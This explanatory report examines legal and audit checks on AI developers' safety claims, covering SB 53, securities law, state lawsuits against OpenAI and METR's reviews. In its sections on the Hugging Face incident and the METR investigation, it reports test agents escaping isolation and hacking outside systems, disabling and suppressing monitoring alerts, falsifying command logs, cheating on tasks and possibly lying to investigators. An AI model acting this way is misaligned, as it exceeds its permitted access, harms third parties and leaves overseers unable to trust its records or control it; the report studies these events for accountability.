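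The final wording is partly a judgement about the future, which makes it harder to challenge in court. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, an opinion can be misleading if the company didn't hold it, or if the company omitted facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. An investor might argue that Anthropic had already observed the acceleration. But METR's range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. That uncertainty would make it difficult to prove the company's description wrong.

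The money at stake is far larger than under SB 53. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If the price fell 10% below the offer price because a false statement was exposed, investors who still held those shares could together claim up to about $8.1 billion. They would probably recover much less, because they must trace their shares to the registered offering and the company can reduce the damages by proving that the fall had other causes. An investor whose shares are still worth more than $83 has no damages under this section, even if the prospectus was false.

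The main weakness of securities law as a safety rule is that it compensates investors for losses, so a false claim that hides a danger to the public without affecting the share price may cost the company nothing. SB 53 has the opposite emphasis and expressly excludes lost share value from its definition of property damage.

Once a company's shares trade, the rules reach further into everyday publications. Investors can bring a claim over a misleading system card or blog post if they relied on it and can show that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. Google and Meta have been public for years, and OpenAI has confidentially filed for its own listing, so these rules cover a growing share of large developers.

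### Which parts of the filing does anyone check?

The independent accountant audits the annual financial statements and their notes. For the months since the last full year, accountants usually do a more limited review, which consists mainly of asking questions and comparing figures. Neither covers the risk factors, the description of the company's models or its claims about AI-accelerated research. The banks selling the shares often have accountants check other numbers in the prospectus against the company's books, but this works only for figures that come from accounting records. Accountants could trace the sales behind the Fortune 500 claim, for instance, but not a figure for how much AI speeds up research.

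Accounting also has rules that AI measurement lacks. According to Observer, about $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. Accounting rules set out how to calculate that figure, and an auditor can check it against them. No comparable rules exist for deciding when progress has "sharply accelerated", so an auditor asked to check that claim would first have to work out what it meant.

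SEC staff read draft filings and may ask a company to substantiate its business claims, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains. Anthropic amended its confidential draft five times before filing publicly in October. Staff review is a much lighter check than an audit, because the staff mostly work from documents and the company's answers. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with the company at least 20 business days after the review ends, so from about mid-December readers may be able to see whether the staff questioned Anthropic's claims about its models.

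Financial figures in a prospectus also have an age limit. National Law Review notes that Anthropic's June 30 accounts would generally have become too old to use on November 13, so the company had to add its September results if the filing was to take effect after that date. Safety tests have no such limit. A company could describe a January evaluation in a November filing, and only the general ban on misleading investors would require it to mention that a stronger model had replaced the one it tested.

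The underwriting banks have the strongest reason to check the unaudited claims. Anthropic's offering had 22 underwriters, and each can face liability under section 11 unless it investigated reasonably. A bank can largely rely on the accountant for audited figures unless it has reason to doubt them, but it has to make its own enquiries about everything else, including claims about AI. Its lawyers therefore typically ask the company for evidence behind each factual statement. These checks are probably the closest thing to an audit of AI claims under securities law, but nobody publishes the results, and the banks earn fees only if the sale goes ahead.

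### How a false statement comes to light

Employees are the people most likely to expose a false statement, and SB 53 protects those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these "covered employees" from giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. An employee who reports a false safety claim therefore doesn't also have to show that the model is dangerous.

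If a covered employee shows that reporting more likely than not contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures every quarter to officers and directors, except any officer whom a disclosure accuses.

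These protections apply only to employees, not to independent contractors who run or grade tests, and they don't cover someone who goes to a newspaper. A data analyst who notices that a published usage figure is wrong probably isn't a covered employee, and SB 53 probably doesn't cover the figure anyway. California's general whistleblower law may protect that analyst for reporting a suspected violation of another law. SB 53 offers no reward, but the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million, so an employee with evidence of a lie that misled investors has a financial reason to report it there. Once a company is publicly listed, federal law also protects employees in any job who report suspected securities fraud.

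California's attorney general, the FTC and the SEC can use subpoenas or similar orders to demand documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit, and the European Commission can request documents under the AI Act. But officials need a reason to open an investigation, and a false figure that looks plausible doesn't give them one. Private investors suing under federal securities law normally can't demand a company's internal documents until a judge finds their complaint strong enough to proceed. To write such a complaint, they need specific facts that are often in those documents.

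An investigation also depends on what records survive. SB 53's five-year rule covers the originals of redacted documents, but not the logs of the tests behind them. A company that routinely deletes logs after three months has probably done nothing wrong unless it expected a lawsuit or investigation, or another rule required it to keep them. If an employee then reported that the company had published the lowest result from five runs, the only evidence of the other four might be the employee's memory and a few messages.

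Misleading statements sometimes come to light when a reader compares what a developer has told customers, regulators and investors about the same facts and notices that the versions don't match. METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report only because the company gave it both. No whistleblower or subpoena was involved, and a less cooperative company could have refused.

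### Does liability make companies say less?

The most common objection to punishing false statements is that it will encourage silence. SB 53 does create this incentive. Each catastrophic risk score a developer publishes beyond the required summary adds legal risk without satisfying any further duty, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving it out. Smaller developers, which don't have to publish any test results, have even less reason to volunteer them.

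The act reduces this problem by protecting a company that checks its figures properly and still gets one wrong, under the good-faith exception, and by requiring large developers to publish a transparency report, so they can't avoid liability by publishing nothing. Neither measure protects the voluntary detail above the legal minimum, which contains most of the useful information. The early evidence is mildly reassuring, since the longest system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI came out in 2026, after the clause took effect, and included unfavourable results. But both companies gain from a reputation for openness, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave after a rival had paid a large penalty.

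Liability can also lead companies to disclose more but less usefully. Mowshowitz described most S-1 filings as "repetitious boilerplate", a familiar result of lawyers listing every risk so that nobody can later complain of an omission. Anthropic's filing had more than 90 pages of risk factors, and readers interpreted it quite differently. Hindustan Times led with its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down the danger. If system cards followed the same pattern, developers might list every possible risk but give few measurements.

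Congress has tried to limit this effect in securities law by protecting company predictions that come with meaningful warnings, although the protection doesn't cover initial public offerings such as Anthropic's. State lawmakers could do something similar for safety reports, for instance by protecting a company that promptly corrects a figure and explains what went wrong. At present, a public correction may give the attorney general the evidence for a case.

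The clause could also discourage scientific debate. Researchers at AI companies disagree about how dangerous their models are, and a statement such as "we think this risk is low" is an opinion that may turn out to be wrong. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect most such opinions, and a court would probably read the clause narrowly to avoid conflict with constitutional protection for speech. Companies are most exposed when they make specific factual claims, such as reporting a score or saying they completed a test, and these are the claims readers most need to be accurate.

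Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to liability. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's November report. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, and acknowledged that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Removing the penalties for false statements would not have persuaded the company to publish that material.

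## How have the rules on misleading statements been enforced so far?

No court appears to have decided yet whether a leading AI developer misled the public about the safety of its models. California's attorney general appears to have brought no public case under SB 53. State officials have instead sued OpenAI under older laws on consumer deception, unfair competition and public nuisance. They built these cases mostly from OpenAI's own publications, press reports, and problems that users and victims noticed. Subpoenas have so far added little public evidence.

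### The first dispute under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework, one step below "Critical". Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

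OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed to, because it reads the safeguards as applying only to a model that combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of internal experts.

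Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

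A judge could settle the argument about wording by reading the framework. But if OpenAI won, other developers would learn that vague commitments are safer than precise ones. The argument about autonomy is harder for outsiders to judge, because a model can lead a public ranking and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, and OpenAI holds the records of its experts' deliberations.

The alleged breach is mainly a failure to follow the framework, which SB 53 penalises separately from false statements. But OpenAI also told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with the act, and the ban on misleading claims about compliance covers statements of that kind. The good-faith exception would probably protect the statement if OpenAI's reading of its own framework was honest and reasonable.

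The Midas Project based its accusation on the framework and system card that OpenAI had published, so it needed no leak or subpoena. To that extent the law worked as its supporters hoped. But Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it.

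The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time and appears to have taken no public action over the release since. If California's general one-year limit on penalty suits applies, the state has until about early February 2027 to sue.

### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. It worked out that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, according to an August 3 letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and 14 other attorneys general. The threat of a penalty for false statements could not have led OpenAI to disclose the attack sooner, because OpenAI did not know about it.

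California officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The act requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no deaths or injuries were reported. The separate duty to report deception by a model requires no injury, but it depends on an increase in catastrophic risk, which a developer could easily dispute. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, has since called it a mistake to adopt this narrower law after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill.

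SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the company disclosed it anyway. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to change the act, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the act to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, so that models could not get around a developer's internal controls.

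These changes would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face. However, the definition of a serious incident includes only harm to third parties. It would not cover a model switching off its own developer's monitoring, although that could be an early sign of the same problem. The proposal, as Constantin described it, also did not include an outside check on whether the monitoring worked.

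Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, thought the cost of the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had argued in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb the cost of regulation. SB 53 already exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties, so the burden on start-ups would depend on whether lawmakers extended the new rules to them.

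### California's suit against OpenAI

The reporting threshold did not stop California from challenging OpenAI's statements about its testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

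California's complaint against OpenAI makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It has no separate claim under SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law, but press accounts do not mention SB 53 as a basis for this one.

Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. They let him challenge OpenAI's testing as well as its statements about that testing, and ask a judge to order changes. California's Unfair Competition Law also has no good-faith exception like SB 53's, so the state doesn't have to argue about whether OpenAI honestly believed what it said.

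The drawback is that each penalty is small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted one for each person misled, and there were 100,000 of them, each defendant would owe $250 million, though the state might struggle to show that so many people had read OpenAI's statements about test security. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more than the penalties.

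The main dispute is over OpenAI's assurance that it ran its tests under strict controls and with constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI said this while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, because a promise of constant oversight is easier to disprove than a claim of strict controls if another company noticed the attack first.

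Bonta draws much of his evidence from OpenAI. After the attack, the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta cited two disclosures by the company. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

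The admission about monitoring is more useful to him than the October and November reports. A statement has to be misleading when the company makes it, and this admission bears directly on what OpenAI had promised before July. The reports show that the problem was serious, but they don't by themselves establish what the company knew or was doing when it gave its assurances.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, so official pressure produced a figure that voluntary disclosure had not. But the public does not know what OpenAI counted as losing control, and some of the cases may have been trivial. Bonta called them "80 known incidents", while IBTimes UK cautioned that they were cases the company had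 reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California disagrees and points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, according to Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. Outsiders can't judge who is right without details of each case.

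The state says it has asked for those details and not received them. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta said in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. He also accused the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. It has also published a technical report and an independent report that it commissioned.

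The state sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, without a full account. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office was still asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. He also thought a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring. Myrow pointed out that the public may learn much less if the two sides settle before trial.

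OpenAI's main public response is that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. OpenAI's own assurances could still be misleading even if the problem is common, but its response raises a fair concern about incentives. Because the state has used OpenAI's later disclosures against it, another developer might conclude that it should investigate less thoroughly or publish less. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about the Hugging Face attack, because the victim already knew, but it had more choice about disclosing the incidents that only its own review uncovered. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that these included unexpected interactions with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census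 Bureau websites.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state objects to what OpenAI told ordinary customers, especially its assurances that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and its advertisements presenting it as reliable help with farming, health and business.

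The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's announcement that its ChatGPT agent surpassed human performance "by a significant margin" in a test on realistic data science tasks. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state cites an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events had errors or misrepresented the news. That study covered several chatbots and a different kind of task, so it doesn't refute the data science claim. It is better evidence against the general impression of reliability that the advertisements gave, especially since the state alleges that the advertisements didn't warn users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

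Florida had little inside information of its own. It claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase for allegations that a plaintiff expects to prove later. It relies on a *New Yorker* investigation based on more than 100 interviews, and on diary entries that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read aloud at the trial of Elon Musk's separate lawsuit against the company. That lawsuit compelled disclosure, but the entries quoted in Florida's complaint concern OpenAI's move towards profit, not the safety of ChatGPT.

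Florida alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI tested the safety of its GPT-4o model in one week instead of the months required, and that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Even an accurate test score would not show whether testing had been rushed. Outsiders usually learn such things only from insiders or in court.

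OpenAI responded to Florida's lawsuit by saying that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. According to The Journal's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*, the suit refers to two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly consulted ChatGPT, and OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support. Florida later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, among other requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

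Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. The Associated Press reported that they accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults through a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

Evidence is easier to find in these cases than in California's. Users can keep their conversations with ChatGPT, and families or police may later recover them, so the company does not hold the only copy. A transcript can show that the chatbot gave dangerous advice to a particular person, but not how often this happens. A company that calls its product safe will probably argue that the worst conversations are rare, and the states would need OpenAI's own usage data to answer that.

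### Investigations without a lawsuit

A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June about its advertising, data practices, treatment of minors and other subjects, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026). OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). In August, Alabama issued its own subpoena over the Hugging Face attack to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

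In an August 3 letter, 15 attorneys general, Alabama's among them, told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including material on earlier intrusions, its policies for safe testing, and staff concerns about safeguards. They warned that failing to preserve them could lead to court sanctions if they sued. Such a demand can save test logs that SB 53 lets a company delete, but this one came only after the attack was public and could not recover records already lost.

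They also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. Their letter relied partly on press reports, including one in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the amount of data its tests produced. SB 53's whistleblower protections would not cover those four people for talking to a journalist.

The Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide investigation after the Hugging Face attack, but Myrow noted that such inquiries can take years. The White House has favoured voluntary commitments. In late September the leaders of several AI companies signed a non-binding accord there, promising "robust internal controls". A company that repeats that promise to customers and breaks it could still face the same kind of deception claim that California has brought against OpenAI.

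## What does an independent audit check, and what have outside reviews found?

California spent much of the autumn trying to get OpenAI's test records by subpoena. An independent audit would give an outsider access to records like these, usually before anyone suspects a problem. The closest examples so far are by METR, which has used internal records to review several of Anthropic's safety claims and the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents.

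### The steps of an audit

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper has 48 authors, several of whom work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that review AI companies, and so have some interest in seeing auditing grow.

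An audit starts with its scope, meaning the claims, models and dates it will cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, since a model that only employees use can still cause harm. Together, audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, the theft or sabotage of important systems and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A single audit can be much narrower, but an auditor who examines only one product will probably have nothing to report about the others.

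The developer then gives the auditor access to whatever the scope requires. This could include the model's internal workings, training records, minutes of safety decisions, figures on how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI tool could summarise material that the company will not show to outsiders.

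Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples and re-run some tests. They should choose their own samples and measures, because a developer that picks them can steer auditors away from its weak spots. Auditors also need to look for failures that aren't on any checklist, as security testers do when they try to break into a network.

Before publication, the developer can correct factual errors but should not influence the conclusions. The audit report states the scope, reasoning and recommendations, and how much confidence the evidence supports. The public might get a redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator get the full text. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to expire once its assumptions no longer hold. A new model or a serious incident would prompt another review, and automated checks would monitor for smaller changes between reviews.

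### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can do very different amounts of work and both report finding no problems. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Confidence it supports | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Can expose errors and weak reasoning, if the company is broadly honest | Yes; the best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
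| **AAL-2** | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Depends less on the company's own statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| **AAL-3** | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with more claims checked directly | Higher still, but without fully ruling out serious deception | No |
| **AAL-4** | The same range, with the fewest assumptions | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | No |

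Nobody can yet do the kind of audit in the bottom row, which matters most for catching lies. Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 shows how much an AAL-1 review can depend on the company. METR used AI to read the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though it often cheated. METR also drew confidence from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The checklist is useful because a company has to commit to specific answers, but a dishonest company could give false ones.

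### Tracing two figures back to the logs

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 34% of the 100 tasks in a test of laboratory skills, and that its safety framework requires extra safeguards at 35%. The auditor would first ask which version of the model took the test, which tools it had, and whether 34% is the result of one run or an average. The developer answers that it is the result of one run.

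Next, the auditor needs a list of every run. The team that ran the test could supply one, but it might leave out the same runs it left out of the system card. The company's computing cluster log is a better source because it records every job regardless of the result. In this example, it lists five runs of the test, with scores of 34%, 41%, 38%, 44% and 43%, which average 40%.

The auditor then opens the files for the published run, checks that the tested model matches the released one, reads the configuration file, and regrades the 66 answers that the developer marked as failures. If the automatic grader had rejected three correct answers, the run should have scored 37%.

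Finally, the auditor repeats the test with the grader repaired. One new run would not settle much, because chance alone typically moves such a score by about five points. Five new runs averaging 43% would have a 95% margin of about 4.3 points either way, so the model's true rate would be clearly above 35%. The auditor could report that the developer did get a score of 34%, but that it misgraded the test and left out four higher runs, and that the developer's own framework calls for extra safeguards. Interviews and internal messages might show whether anyone hid the runs on purpose, but the finding does not depend on that.

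Suppose the same company also reports that AI wrote 80% of the code it merged in August, meaning the code it accepted into its main software. The auditor has no test to repeat, but the system that stores the code records every change. The auditor finds 10,000 changes of similar size, of which 8,000 are tagged as written by an AI agent. This matches the published figure, so the auditor then checks whether the tags are right.

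The auditor picks 200 tagged changes at random and compares them with the logs of the agents' sessions. In 20 of them, an engineer wrote the code and used the agent only to submit it. The auditor also picks 200 untagged changes and finds that AI wrote 10 of them. AI therefore wrote about 73% of all changes (90% of the tagged 80%, plus 5% of the remaining 20%). The margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the developer overstated the figure, though careless tagging is a more likely explanation than a lie.

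Some published figures are not based on logs. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's leaders estimate Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, counting scripts and experimental code. Engineers may throw away many scripts without storing them centrally, so an auditor would have no complete list to sample from. The auditor could check the share of merged code that Claude wrote and label the rest as management's estimate.

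### METR's reviews of Anthropic

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR then asked for more evidence and received it in writing and in conversation, and both sides revised their texts several times. METR (2025) judged the redactions in Anthropic's public version justified on balance.

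METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found in March 2026 that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the weak staff survey, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research earlier than the company's argument assumed. Anthropic had also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it did not publish, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

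METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much further. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

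The main estimate came from an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, and METR could not tell why. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic supplied the scores, so any undetected error in them would affect METR's result.

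Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR, which had inside access, reached a higher figure than the factor of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump with Mythos. Even a perfect analysis of the public scores could therefore have missed the trend.

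In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

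Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Anthropic's worry that the details could help rivals speed up is reasonable when the danger under review is that AI research is moving too fast. Readers still have to trust METR, but it sells no competing model and published a higher estimate than Anthropic's own.

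METR complained that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration from AI, partly because the public and private versions were worded differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but left out too much of the company's uncertainty.

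In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a point on which it disagreed with Anthropic.

Anthropic chose to allow this scrutiny. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

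Some outside reviews test a company's defences directly. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. A METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Anthropic's count of the dangerous actions its monitor blocked could be accurate without revealing such gaps.

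### How independent was the OpenAI investigation?

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study how its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and they published their findings on August 26. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) described the arrangement as one in which "the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company."

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports much of this, but calling OpenAI a "funder" needs some qualification. OpenAI gave the investigators free credits for running its models, of which they used about $400,000 worth, but it paid METR no fee. Donations fund METR, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

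The tool METR used is a bigger problem. METR wrote that it had to delegate much of its analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". TNW identified the model that did the reading as GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR lists among the models OpenAI was testing when the attack began. TNW reported that the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

They had little choice but to use AI. Three people had six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. If all three had only read transcripts for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each. They could have reduced the conflict by having another company's model reread a sample, although OpenAI might not have let its transcripts leave its own systems.

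In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had also made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All of the cases METR saw were small, but they weaken the assumption in the worked examples above that a raw log is accurate. An auditor may need a second record that the model cannot access.

The report would probably have been less accurate and less complete if the investigators had been given only the two days OpenAI first planned. OpenAI invited them back twice. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. OpenAI also gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the earlier data.

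OpenAI also set the review's scope. Fortune (2026) reported that the review covered July 7 to 13. METR gives the official start as June 26, though almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The review excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. METR's findings therefore concern the agents' actions and do little to settle California's allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its oversight of the tests.

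On July 28, the day before the first visit, METR published its view of what such investigations require. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reported. OpenAI provided many transcripts and answered questions, but the limits on scope prevented a proper study of how training had contributed.

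OpenAI could redact non-public information here too. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the draft's emphasis and tone. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

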